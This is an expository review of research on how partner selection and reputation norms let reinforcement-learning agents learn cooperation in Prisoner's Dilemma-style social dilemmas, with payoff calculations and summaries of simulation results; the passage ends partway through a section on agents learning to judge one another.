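# Partner selection and reputation as routes to cooperation among learning agents

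## The problem of cooperation and what evolutionary theory predicts

Partner selection and reputation are two mechanisms that can sustain cooperation among agents that each pursue their own reward. Partner selection is any rule that lets agents choose, keep or leave the agents they interact with. Reputation is information about an agent's past conduct that others can use, such as its last action, a label or a score. Biologists and economists have long studied both mechanisms to explain why people help strangers. Computer scientists took them up because programs that each learn to maximise their own reward usually learn to exploit one another.

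This happens in social dilemmas, situations in which each party gains by acting selfishly, yet all are worse off if everyone does. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the two-player version in which defecting always pays the individual more. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave their learning agents these payoffs:

| An agent's own payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
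|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the partner does, defecting earns exactly one point more. Yet two defectors get 1 each where two cooperators would have had 3.

Theorists often describe the same game as a donation, in which an agent that cooperates incurs a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b. The table shows the payoffs when both agents choose simultaneously whether to donate, with c = 1, b = 3 and one point added to every payoff. The later predictions depend on the benefit-to-cost ratio, here 3, which measures how much the partner gains for each point the cooperator gives up.

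Under random matching, agents have no influence over whom they meet. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 3x per round on average and a defector earns 4x + (1 − x), which is 3x + 1. The defector earns one point more for every value of x, so any process that favours higher earners eliminates cooperation. Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini (2024), in *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, take it as well known that mass defection follows without some further mechanism.

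### Agents that learn from their own rewards

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards, and Q-learning is one of its simpler methods. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, its estimate of the long-run reward of taking that action there. After every action it corrects one of these estimates:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

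Here r is the reward the agent has just received and s′ is its next situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The term in brackets is the difference between the outcome's value and the value the agent expected. If the game ends after each action, the term for future rewards is zero. An agent with α = 0.05 that rated defection at 2 and then earned 4 from it would then raise its rating to 2.1.

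An agent that always takes the action it currently rates best might never find out that another is better. Q-learners therefore choose actions at random some of the time, and the exploration rate is how often they do so. At a rate of 0.1, an agent chooses at random in one decision out of ten, with equal chances of cooperating and defecting.

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi trained their agents as independent learners, which learn only from their own rewards and treat the other agents as part of their environment. But Q-learning works best when the environment's rules stay the same. If the other agents are learning too, cooperating with a certain kind of partner may earn 3 early in training and 0 later, though nothing the agent can observe has changed. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. A common precaution is to empty each agent's store of experiences after every episode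 (a run of many rounds), so that it trains only on recent behaviour.

That keeps the data current, but it does not let an agent foresee that its own defection will teach others to defect. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) point out in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* that defection therefore looks better than it is. They add that agents behave so erratically early in training that a partner's actions are a poor guide to its strategy.

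Under random matching, an agent's action has no effect on whom it meets next or, as long as the others ignore its record, on how they treat it. Its expected future reward is therefore the same whether it cooperates or defects, and the only difference is the one point it gains by defecting. In the partner-selection paper by Anastassacos and colleagues, Q-learners paired at random quickly learned to defect, as expected, and never learned a cooperative strategy.

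### Reciprocity and partner selection

An agent practices direct reciprocity when it responds to how its partner has treated it. The best-known such strategy, Tit-for-Tat, cooperates if the partner's last recorded action was cooperation and defects otherwise. Suppose that after each round two players meet again with probability δ. Two Tit-for-Tat players who open with cooperation earn 3 a round. A player who switches to permanent defection earns 4 once and 1 in each later round, so switching brings no expected gain if δ is at least 1/3.

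Mutual Tit-for-Tat is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. García and Traulsen (2025) note in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that permanent defection is also an equilibrium in a repeated game with the same four payoffs. Opening with cooperation against someone who never cooperates only forfeits a point.

Indirect reciprocity means responding to how a partner has treated others. It does not require two agents to meet more than once, but someone has to record how agents behave and share that record. García and Traulsen cite the summary that direct reciprocity needs a face and indirect reciprocity needs a name. Tit-for-Tat can be either, and it is indirect when an agent responds to its partner's last recorded action towards any agent, not only towards itself.

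Partner selection affects which agents interact. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, contrasts it with "partner control", where an agent cannot pick its partner and can only decide how to treat it. An agent that can choose its partner can respond to defection by leaving. Under the Out-for-Tat rule, an agent stays with a partner that cooperated and leaves one that defected. Being able to choose partners also changes what reinforcement learners learn about cooperating.

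### What earns a good reputation

An agent in a reputation system uses an action rule to decide whether to cooperate or defect, given the reputations involved. The social norm is the rule for assigning an agent a good or bad reputation based on its observed action. If agents consider only whether their partner is good or bad, four action rules are possible: always cooperate, always defect, cooperate only with good partners, and cooperate only with bad partners. Theorists call an agent that cooperates only with good partners a discriminator.

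A norm that considers both the action and the partner's reputation has four cases to cover, which makes 16 possible norms. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016), in *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies*, concentrate on four of them:

| Norm | Helps a good partner | Refuses a good partner | Helps a bad partner | Refuses a bad partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
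| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |

Image scoring judges agents by their last action alone. An agent that refuses to help a defector gets the same bad score as one that cheats an honest partner, and the next discriminator it meets will refuse to help it. To protect its score, an agent must help defectors too, and once every agent does that, defecting carries no penalty.

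Stern judging removes the conflict, because defecting against a bad agent earns a good reputation and helping one earns a bad reputation. An agent with a bad reputation can also regain a good one with one correct move. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, named the norm after it emerged from a simulation of 64 tribes of 64 individuals, in which each tribe had its own norm. Within a tribe, individuals with higher payoffs passed on their action rules more often. When two tribes came into conflict, the loser shifted its norm towards the winner's. Norms could also take account of the acting agent's own earlier reputation, but the norm that prevailed ignored it under every form of conflict simulated.

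Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, derive a condition that makes the difference between the norms exact. Let Δv be the long-run value of having a good reputation rather than a bad one. With a given partner, cooperating is the better move when

$$[\,R(C) - R(D)\,]\,\Delta v > c$$

where R(C) and R(D) are the probabilities of coming out with a good reputation after cooperating and after defecting. In a population of discriminators, under any norm in the table, Δv is simply b: a good name is worth one extra donation before the next judgement replaces it.

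Without errors, R(C) − R(D) is 1 with a good partner under all four norms, and cooperating gives the higher payoff because b exceeds c. With a bad partner, the difference is −1 under stern judging and 0 under simple standing and shunning, so refusing, as discriminators do, gives the higher payoff. Under image scoring, the difference is 1 with a bad partner too. A discriminator would therefore do better by also helping bad partners, so a population of discriminators is unstable.

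Discriminating is evolutionarily stable under stern judging, which means that when everyone does it, a rare newcomer with any other action rule earns strictly less. Cooperation can therefore last. But the same inequality makes universal defection stable too, under stern judging or any other norm. If everyone always defects, a good reputation brings no benefit, so Δv is 0 and a cooperator gives up c for no return. Anastassacos and colleagues, in their reputation paper, compare the result to a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if the others cooperate and defecting is best if they defect.

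### How much cooperation the models predict

Stability conditions show where a population can settle, but not how much time a real population would spend in each of those states. Santos, Santos and Pacheco calculated those times for small populations. In their model, individuals start with one of the four action rules and meet in random pairs, one as donor and one as recipient. A bystander gives the donor a new reputation under the prevailing norm, and everybody learns of it. From time to time, an individual compares its average payoff with another's, and the higher the other's payoff is relative to its own, the more likely it is to copy the other's rule. Very rarely, an individual switches to one of the four rules at random.

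At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, stern judging produced the most cooperation at every population size tested. A population of 50 spent about half its time with the labels reversed, so that everyone was labelled "bad" and cooperated with others labelled "bad". The labels have no meaning until agents settle on one, which is an obstacle for agents that have to learn what they mean.

For 10 agents at the same ratio, such models predict up to 75% cooperation according to one passage of the reputation paper by Anastassacos and colleagues, and up to 70% according to another. Some of the shortfall from 100% is built in. Santos and colleagues let 8% of intended donations fail, so no norm in their model could raise cooperation above 92%.

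Partner choice can largely replace a well-designed norm. Roberts kept image scoring, which is flawed because it lowers an individual's score even for a justified refusal to help. He made the benefit of receiving help only twice what the helper lost, and let strategies evolve in a population of 10,000. With random pairing, cooperation rose and collapsed in cycles and averaged 52%. When individuals could turn down partners until they found one with a good score, it averaged 96%, because they seldom had to refuse help to a defector and so seldom damaged their own scores. Standing, a norm that excuses justified refusals, reached 85% with random pairing and 96% with choice, so its extra information added almost nothing once individuals could choose. However, these simulations gave every individual the ability to choose, with no penalty for using it. When choosiness had to evolve, about half the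 population did without it and cooperation averaged 88%.

These percentages depend heavily on what the modeller allows to vary. In the work on stern judging by Santos and colleagues, everyone applies the same norm, and only action rules compete. García and Traulsen describe how cooperation collapses in a population of 50 when individuals can also adopt any of the 16 norms, which gives 64 combinations instead of four. Individuals with the same action rule but different norms earn the same, so the norms drift freely and eventually stop protecting cooperators. The 70 to 75% is therefore a prediction about populations that already agree on how to judge.

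The prediction also assumes that agents copy one another. In these models, complete strategies such as discriminating are on a fixed list, and an agent needs only to see another agent prosper with one to adopt it. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) point out in *Collective cooperative intelligence* that this requires agents to observe one another's strategies and success, and to share the same standard of success. An independent Q-learner learns only from its own rewards. It has to discover separately that it benefits from cooperating with good partners and that it does not benefit from cooperating with bad ones, while the other agents are still changing how they respond to reputations.

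García and Traulsen see a benefit in this because the modeller no longer hand-picks the strategies. They also expect mechanisms that align individual and group incentives to work however agents learn. That seems too hopeful where defection remains an equilibrium, because the learning process then affects which equilibrium the population reaches. Q-learners under stern judging, for example, fall well short of the predicted 70%.

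The gap matters to a research programme that Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues promoted in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They proposed that AI researchers directly study how people and machines can improve their joint welfare, because machine agents will act for particular people and affect others, for example in traffic, where interests partly conflict. They were interested in reputation because an agent can put it up as collateral even in a passing encounter, and in norms because they can create order without a central authority. They also warned that better cooperation can help cartels and criminals. Barfuss and colleagues argue for combining evolutionary theory, which can map out all the stable outcomes, with reinforcement learning, which can represent agents that must find their own way to one. In their example, two idealised learners share a resource that may collapse if they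 defect. Both end up defecting when the discount factor is below 0.7 and cooperating when it is above 0.85. Between those values, the outcome depends on the strategies they start with.

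## Simulations in which learning agents choose their partners

A Q-learner that can lose partners has a reason to cooperate that it lacks under random matching, because its current action affects its later games. It still has to learn this from its own rewards while every other agent is learning too. In the partner-selection study by Anastassacos and colleagues, learners of the same kind always defected when paired at random but came to cooperate when they could choose their partners.

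### Four phases on the way to cooperation

In each round of that simulation, every agent sees the last action of every other agent and picks one of them to play with. The chosen agent cannot refuse. Any number of agents can pick the same partner, so a popular agent may play many games in a round and an unpopular one only the game it starts itself. Each pair plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once. An agent has separate neural networks for picking partners and for playing. Picking earns no reward, so agents have to learn from the results of their games which partners are worth picking.

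When an agent plays, it sees only its partner's last action. That leaves four possible strategies: always cooperate, always defect, Tit-for-Tat, and reverse Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators. The partner may have taken that action towards any agent, so Tit-for-Tat is mostly a form of indirect reciprocity here.

Over 14 runs, the agents went through four phases. At first almost all of them learned to defect, as in the random-matching control, because they could not yet pick partners well and a record of cooperation brought no reward. From about episode 2,500, they began picking partners that had just cooperated and then defecting against them, so exploitation rose and mutual defection fell steeply. From about episode 5,000, exploitation fell too, because more agents had learned Tit-for-Tat and a partner that had just cooperated was now more likely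 to retaliate. Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome at around episode 10,000, when 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their last game. After about 15,000 episodes the population stabilized, with a clear majority of games ending in mutual cooperation.

Tit-for-Tat was the most common strategy by then, but it did not earn the most. As under image scoring, an agent that punishes a defector damages its own record, and here that makes others less likely to pick it. Agents that always cooperate avoid this penalty and still benefit when others retaliate. Tit-for-Tat probably spread anyway because a Q-learner compares the two actions it could take against a partner with a given record, not its total earnings with those of other agents. Against a probable defector, defecting earns more immediately. Partner selection can also support other kinds of retaliation. In *Investigating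 the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) report more cooperation when agents combine partner selection with direct punishment than when they use direct punishment alone.

### What an invitation is worth

A short calculation, not in the study but based on its payoffs, helps explain the order of the phases. Defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating in the current game, whatever the partner does. An agent that is picked by a cooperator and cooperates in return earns 3 points. If a defection means that q fewer cooperators pick the agent later, on average, it loses 3q points, so defecting lowers its total score once q exceeds 1/3. Every agent picks one partner per round, so the average agent is picked once per round. Once others pick carefully, a defector can easily be picked a third less often.

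However, a cooperating agent scores 0 when a defector invites it. If a share p of the inviting agents cooperate, and each defection loses an agent q invitations on average, cooperating scores higher than defecting only when 3pq exceeds 1. Early in training, q is near 0 because agents do not yet choose partners by their records. In the second phase, q is high, but p is low because most agents seek out cooperators to exploit them. If p is 1/3, an agent would have to lose more than one invitation per defection before cooperating became worthwhile. The calculation ignores retaliation by Tit-for-Tat agents, which lowers the return from defecting further.

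In this study, random exploration produced the first cooperators. The exploration rate was 0.05 when agents played and 0.1 when they picked partners, so even an agent that rated defection higher cooperated in one game out of 40. With more exploration, the population went through the phases faster but ended up cooperating less, because random defections are harmful among cooperators. With too little exploration, it failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

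### Leaving a partner instead of choosing one

In real settings, agents can rarely choose freely from the whole population. In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) gave agents only the option of leaving their current partner. The 20 agents started in random pairs and played 20 rounds per episode. Before each round, either partner could end the pairing, and both then joined a pool for random rematching. An agent whose partner cooperated earned 5 points for defecting and 4 for cooperating. The agents used Boltzmann exploration, in which an agent is more likely to take actions it rates more highly, and its choices become less random as the differences between its ratings grow.

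Nearly 80% of the agents were cooperating at episode 100,000, and cooperation levelled off at about 85% in runs twice as long. The agents learned Out-for-Tat well before they learned Tit-for-Tat. Leung and Turrini explain that Out-for-Tat is easier to learn because an agent benefits from staying with a cooperator whatever its own strategy, and it loses nothing by leaving a defector. Cooperators that left defectors eventually found one another and stayed together, which gave Tit-for-Tat time to spread. When the experimenters imposed Out-for-Tat from the start, cooperation rose sooner but reached a similar level, a little over 80%.

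Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out mathematically when leaving helps. Their agents do not rate actions as Q-learners do, but adjust their probability of cooperating directly, in the direction that has earned more. All of them follow Out-for-Tat. Suppose potential partners cooperate with different probabilities y, whose average is μ. An agent that defects in the first of two rounds gets a random new partner, which cooperates with probability μ. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner cooperated too, and otherwise gets a random new one. The probability that its second partner cooperates is then

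$$E[\,y \cdot y + (1-y)\,\mu\,] = \mu + \mathrm{Var}(y)$$

where Var(y) is the variance of y, a measure of how much the agents differ. Cooperating therefore improves the next partner by exactly this variance. With b and c as the benefit and cost of cooperating, the total advantage of cooperating over the two rounds is

$$\Delta G = b\,\mathrm{Var}(y) - 2c$$

If all agents are equally cooperative, any replacement is as good as the partner it replaces, so losing a partner is no punishment. The variance of a probability is at most 1/4, so by this formula b must exceed 8c for two rounds to be enough (the paper states a weaker bound, 4c). Longer episodes relax the condition because an agent can keep a good partner for many rounds. Even then, the population in this model splits into a cluster of cooperators and a cluster of defectors instead of becoming fully cooperative. A population of identical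 agents can develop the necessary differences in cooperativeness by chance, and does so faster at a higher learning rate.

Leung and Turrini's agents could still see a new partner's last action. In *Defection at First Sight* (2026), Russell, Leung and Turrini removed this information, so agents knew nothing about a new partner until after their first game. The agents learned to defect in that game and then stay with their partner whatever it did. From the second game on, most of them always cooperated or played Tit-for-Tat, and many left partners that defected. The initial defection protects cooperation by making it unprofitable to keep switching partners. If everyone cooperated with strangers, an agent could defect, leave and earn 5 points every round, because new partners couldn't see its past actions. When strangers defect first, an agent that keeps leaving earns only 1 point a round,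 while one that stays can earn 3 points in every later round. But cooperation took about a million episodes to stabilise.

The option to leave a partner also helps exploiters escape punishment. In *Repeated Games with Partner Choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) ran evolutionary simulations and found that, on balance, the option substantially increased cooperation.

### Learning which ties to keep in a network

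In a network, agents have several partners at once, and a defector can exploit all its neighbours. In their study of loyalty, Leung and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents, with an average of 30 neighbours, that learned when to cut a tie but not how to play. Each agent was a cooperator or a defector and, as in the evolutionary models, tended to copy neighbours with higher payoffs.

Over 90% of the agents learned Out-for-Tat within the first fifth of the simulation, whether ties changed quickly or slowly. But full cooperation followed only if agents revised their ties often enough relative to their strategies. Otherwise defectors prospered early, others copied them, and some agents went back to keeping every tie. This "loyalty" made sense because a random replacement for a defector would probably be another defector, as the variance formula suggests. Imposing Out-for-Tat allowed cooperation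 with slower tie changes. At very fast rates, though, it left pairs of defectors cut off from everyone else, with no cooperator to meet or copy, because the rules did not let an agent cut its last tie.

*Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks* (Fan, Leung and Turrini, 2025) describes agents that used Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, to learn both how to play and which ties to keep. The 100 agents all started connected. Either partner could cut a tie, but both had to agree to a new one, and neither could see a stranger's record when deciding. The population reached full cooperation, on average over 200 simulations, when there were as many tie decisions as games, but cooperation stayed below 20% when there were no tie decisions.

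Between these extremes, cooperation unexpectedly fell and then rose as tie changes became more frequent. About 95% of agents cooperated at one tie decision per thousand games, and about 40% at ten per thousand. Cooperation reached 100% only at 0.1 or 0.2 tie decisions per game (the paper gives both figures). Fan and colleagues attribute the high cooperation at the slow end to a sparse network. The slowest setting allows one tie decision per episode, but over 200,000 episodes that adds up to about 40 for each possible tie, enough to remove most ties.

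*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) provides independent evidence that sparse networks help cooperation. It placed 32 deep Q-learners on fixed networks and paired them with random neighbours. Most random networks with more than a fifth of the possible ties ended in complete mutual defection. Agents with few neighbours meet the same ones repeatedly, so reciprocity has more effect. The V-shaped result implies that as designers give agents more freedom to change partners, cooperation can fall before it rises.

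### How much agents need to see

In the original study, all agents could see everyone's last action. *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this information agents need to cooperate. The study kept the original payoffs and free choice of partners, but let each agent remember only what others had last done to it. With this direct experience alone, mutual cooperation stayed below 20%, and exploitation became the most common outcome.

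Two changes raised the rate of mutual cooperation. In the original design, only the agent that picked a partner used the game to learn how to pick partners. When the chosen agent did so too, mutual cooperation rose above 40%. The larger gain came from the Observer Model, which adds one randomly chosen witness to each game. The witness records what both players did and can later use that record to pick partners and decide how to treat them. With 30 agents, over 90% of games ended in mutual cooperation after about 17,000 episodes, averaged over 20 simulations.

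One witness per game gives agents little information. Thirty agents play 30 games a round, so on average each agent plays in two and witnesses one. Witnessing a game adds two records to the two an agent gets from its own games, which still leaves most of the other 29 agents' latest actions unseen. The extra records are valuable because they concern agents that it might not otherwise have met. Agents with only direct experience picked an average of 1.5 different partners per episode and suffered when a familiar partner changed its strategy. With observers, they picked an average of 4.26. Tit-for-Tat agents in particular received more invitations, and their survival limited defection.

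In a separate test, Leung and colleagues found that agents can cooperate without constant access to public records. The agents could use everyone's true last action only some of the time and relied on their own memory otherwise. Mutual cooperation reached about 85% when the public information was available 30% of the time, and it matched the full-information results when the information was available 80% of the time. In the Observer Model, cooperation declined only slightly as the population grew. With 50 agents and one witness per game, mutual cooperation fell to about 85%, and adding a second witness brought it back above 90%. Larger populations probably need more observation, but the simulations did not go beyond 50 agents.

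More information about potential partners can also hinder cooperation. Son and colleagues repeated the partner-selection experiment with 32 agents and varied what the agents knew about one another. Showing the last five or ten actions instead of one did not significantly change the final level of mutual cooperation, but it delayed the peak from about round 50,000 to about round 100,000. Longer records helped exploiters find victims that would not retaliate, because a Tit-for-Tat agent's record shows occasional defections from punishing others, while the record of an agent that always cooperates shows almost none.

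Mutual cooperation fell below 30% when agents knew their partner's identity but saw only its last action. A defector then has to learn only that it can exploit the one agent it picks, while a cooperator receives invitations from many agents and has to learn to retaliate against each separately. Records of five or ten actions brought mutual cooperation back above 50%, because agents relied more on how a partner had behaved and less on its identity.

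### Tuned parameters and simple strategies

The percentages depend on carefully chosen settings. Leung and colleagues searched for good values of the learning and exploration rates for the Observer Model. When the exploration rate was 0.05 instead of 0.01, mutual cooperation stayed below 80%, because more agents learned to cooperate unconditionally and the population became less able to resist defectors. When it was 0.005, cooperation began to grow at episode 25,000 instead of 12,500. Leung and Turrini also caution that their opting-out result may not hold with a fixed exploration rate. These results show that selfish learners can learn to cooperate, but they give little idea of how often they would with untuned settings.

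The agents of Anastassacos and colleagues could not refuse an invitation, and allowing refusal could also change the outcome. In *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues let evolving agents both choose and refuse partners. Most populations became almost fully cooperative, but when agents tolerated few defections, or when refusal and isolation carried little penalty, some populations ended with every agent isolated. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi studied populations whose agents have different moral motives in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024).

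A more serious limitation is that most of these agents can learn only four ways of playing, none of which takes the agent's own record into account. This rules out an obvious way to cheat, in which an exploiter alternates between defecting and cooperating, and cooperates only to clean its record. With the payoffs of the original study, it would earn 4 points from any cooperative partner when it defects with a clean record. When it cooperates, it would earn 3 from a partner that always cooperates and 0 from a Tit-for-Tat agent. If a fraction *a* of its partners always cooperate and the rest play Tit-for-Tat, it would average (4 + 3*a*)/2 points a game, which is more than the 3 points from steady cooperation when *a* exceeds 2/3.

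This calculation leaves out the invitations an agent loses while its record is bad. If Tit-for-Tat is common enough, it also greatly reduces the return from alternating. With their own payoffs and a discount factor of 0.99, Son and colleagues calculate a long-run return of 0.15 for alternating against a Tit-for-Tat partner and 20 for always cooperating. But an exploiter that could recognise unconditional cooperators would pick them for the moves that clean its record, and would average 3.5. Longer records would expose the alternation but would also help exploiters recognise unconditional cooperators.

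## Simulations in which learning agents rely on reputations

A good record brings an agent more games when others can pick their partners, but under random matching it can only bring better treatment from the next partner, and only if that partner pays attention to records. In their reputation study, Anastassacos and colleagues tested whether Q-learners can discover this on their own and found that they mostly could not.

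### Learning what a label means

Ten agents met in random pairs for 200 rounds per episode. Each agent carried a public label, 0 or 1. An agent that cooperated lost 1 point, and its partner gained b points. After each game, an observer gave both agents new labels according to a fixed norm, with one error in a thousand.

The study numbers action rules and norms with a four-digit binary code. An action rule covers the four combinations of the agent's own label and its partner's label, each 0 or 1. With the agent's own label first, the cases run 00, 01, 10, 11, and the code has a 1 wherever the agent cooperates. An agent using action rule 5 (0101) therefore cooperates only with partners labelled 1, while one using rule 10 (1010) cooperates only with partners labelled 0. For norms, the four cases are defecting against a 0, defecting against a 1, cooperating with a 0 and cooperating with a 1,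 and each digit is the label the agent receives. Stern judging is norm 9 (1001) and image scoring is norm 3 (0011). Norm 0 gives everyone the label 0 whatever they do.

Agents face two coordination problems. They have to agree on what a label means and, if no central observer assigns the labels, on how to assign them. Agreeing on the meaning is hard because rules 5 and 10 work equally well under norm 9. Agents using rule 5 end up with label 1 and agents using rule 10 end up with label 0, so in a mixed population agents cooperate with those who use the same rule and defect against those who use the other.

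If everyone else already uses rule 5 under norm 9, an agent has good reason to cooperate. With b = 5, its payoffs are:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Each later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep cooperating | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Defect once, then repair the label | 5 | −1 | 4 |

The defector gains 1 point in round 1 and receives the label 0. Its next partner refuses to help it, and keeps a good label because norm 9 approves of refusing to help an agent labelled 0. To regain a good label, the defector has to cooperate in that same round while receiving nothing, which leaves it 5 points worse off for the round than a steady cooperator. Cooperation therefore pays if the discount factor exceeds 1/5. The same threshold applies to an agent that defects forever, which earns 5 once and 0 afterwards. The learners in the study had a discount factor of 0.99.

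The learning agents still mostly defected. At b = 5, they cooperated barely more often under norm 9 than under norm 0, where labels carry no information. At b = 10, cooperation averaged over 20 runs reached only about 40%.

The payoffs may explain this. Suppose a good label raises by d the probability that the next partner cooperates. The label is worth 5d points in the next round, and an agent gives up 1 point to earn it, so earning it is worthwhile only if d exceeds about 1/5. In the worked example d is 1, but among untrained agents that ignore labels it is 0. Random exploration produced the first cooperators in the partner-selection study, but it helps little here because an agent acting at random helps partners with bad labels as often as partners with good ones.

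A second explanation is that the learners may not have been able to see their own label. The paper is unclear on this, because its action rules take account of the agent's own label but its description of the learning algorithm mentions only the partner's. If learners could not see their own label, Q-learning would hardly ever credit an action with the reputation it earned, because the next partner's label does not depend on what the agent has just done. The estimate of future reward would be the same on average after cooperating as after defecting. However, the learners did cooperate in later experiments, which suggests that they could see their own label.

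### Fixed reciprocators and rewards for self-play

Anastassacos and colleagues then replaced some of the learners with agents that always follow rule 5. With b = 5 and norm 9, cooperation rose abruptly once these fixed reciprocators made up 20% of the population. The learners also adopted rule 5 instead of cooperating with everyone, because they would have lost their good label by helping a partner with a bad one. Rule 10 disappeared, so the reciprocators had also determined what the labels meant. Under norm 0, the reciprocators had no such effect.

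The 20% threshold is close to the value implied by the payoffs. With two reciprocators among ten agents, a learner meets a reciprocator in two rounds out of nine on average. A good label is then worth 10/9 points in the next round even if every other learner defects, slightly more than the 1 point a learner gives up to earn it. With a single reciprocator, the label is worth only 5/9. Two reciprocators are therefore just enough to make universal defection by the learners unstable. By the same reasoning, a lower benefit-to-cost ratio would require a larger share of reciprocators.

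The other remedy was an "introspective" reward, which depends partly on how an agent's strategy would do against itself:

$$R_i = \alpha U_i + (1-\alpha) S_i$$

Here U is the payoff from the actual game and S is the payoff the agent would get from playing a copy of itself. By this formula, α = 1 means no introspection, but the text describes it as maximum introspection, so a setting of 0.6 could put either 60% or 40% of the weight on self-play. The paper also gives the best value of α as 0.8 in one place and 0.6 in another.

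With either weight, agents would no longer face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two copies of an agent earn 4 each if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while defecting against a real partner gains only 1 point. Once self-play has more than a fifth of the weight, cooperating is better even without future rewards. Cooperation among agents with this reward is therefore weaker evidence that reputation produces cooperation than the results with fixed reciprocators.

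Introspection alone raised cooperation to at most 75%. Almost 90% of the learned strategies responded to labels, but agents were sometimes split between rules 5 and 10, because an agent's copy always reads the labels the same way the agent does. Combining the remedies solved this problem, and 5% reciprocators with α = 0.6 produced at least 90% cooperation.

### Norms for a population with two groups

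A fixed norm can also be unfair. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) divided a population into two groups and let agents respond both to a partner's reputation and to whether the partner belonged to their own group. The norm could also depend on group membership, for example by applying stern judging within groups and the more lenient simple standing between them. This gives 256 possible norms. They cite Airbnb as a real case where group identity matters alongside reputation, since guests with distinctly African American names had a 12% lower acceptance rate.

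In each pair, only one agent decided whether to donate. The recipient treated whatever it received as the reward for its own most recent decision as a donor. The learning rule therefore already linked an action to its reputational reward, so the agents did not have to discover that link.

Even so, Q-learners cooperated less on average than the evolutionary analysis of the same model suggested, and fewer norms led them to cooperate fairly. When the benefit of cooperation was low, cooperation required some agents to be cooperative from the start. In the evolutionary analysis, a minority could not sustain cooperation even among its own members if the majority defected, but a defecting minority did not have this effect on the majority.

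### Adding punishment or adaptive exploration

Agents could also make defection unprofitable by punishing it, but punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, so each agent would prefer to leave it to others. A reputation for punishing defectors might make up for that loss by attracting better partners. Dasgupta and Musolesi tested this idea in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, using populations of five deep Q-learners and repeating each experiment 20 times. Agents either chose a partner by reputation or received one at random, and then played ten rounds with it. Cooperating added 1 to an agent's public score and defecting subtracted 1. Punishing a defector added 2, and punishing a cooperator subtracted 3.

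Punishing took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from its target. When punishers got 7 points back for punishing a defector, a net loss of 3, no population learned to punish and all ended in defection. When they got 12 back, a net gain of 2, every population learned to cooperate, including those with random partners. The size of this reward therefore decided whether populations cooperated, and the prospect of better partners could not make up for a net loss. If the 10 points represent resources that are used up, someone also has to supply the reward, because the defector's loss of 3 covers only a quarter of the 12 points.

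The failure with partner selection may not conflict with its earlier success without punishment, because the two studies used different conditions. These agents chose partners only once every ten rounds and trained for 2,000 episodes, while agents in the earlier study needed about five times as many episodes to reach cooperation. Dasgupta and Musolesi report that 2,000 episodes were enough for behaviour to settle.

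Adding partner selection to direct punishment helped only slightly, and only with the profitable payment. Punishment by third parties led to more cooperation, and allowing both kinds of punishment led to the most. But populations with both kinds earned the least in total, because agents kept punishing cooperators, which destroyed 13 points each time. Populations with only direct punishment earned the most, although about a tenth of their agents still defected.

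A further experiment removed both punishment and partner selection. Agents could still use public scores and past actions when deciding how to play, but they all ended up defecting. Binary labels had also failed, so this result suggests that a more detailed score does not solve the problem.

Reputation can also affect how often agents explore. In Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, Q-learners on a grid set their exploration rates by comparing their own reputation with their neighbours' average. At the strongest setting and with a baseline rate of 1%, an agent with the lowest possible reputation among neighbours with the highest would explore about a third of the time. With the reputations reversed, it would explore about three times in 10,000 moves. Agents with poor reputations thus get more chances to try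 cooperating, while respected agents make fewer accidental defections. Cooperation rose under this rule and fell when the researchers reversed the rule. The effect was stronger when cooperation by a low-reputation agent, or defection by a high-reputation one, changed its reputation more than usual. The agents' reward also includes reputation, so the model does not show that purely selfish learners would respond the same way.

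### Learning how to judge others

In the simulations described so far, fixed rules assigned the reputation labels. Anastassacos and colleagues also let Q-learners assign them. After each game, a randomly chosen third agent judged both players, based on their actions and their partners' labels. Judging earned no reward, and the verdict mainly affected how other agents would treat the players, so a judge learned very little from its own rewards about whether it had judged well. Meanwhile, the agents quickly learned to defect regardless of the labels, which made the labels useless.

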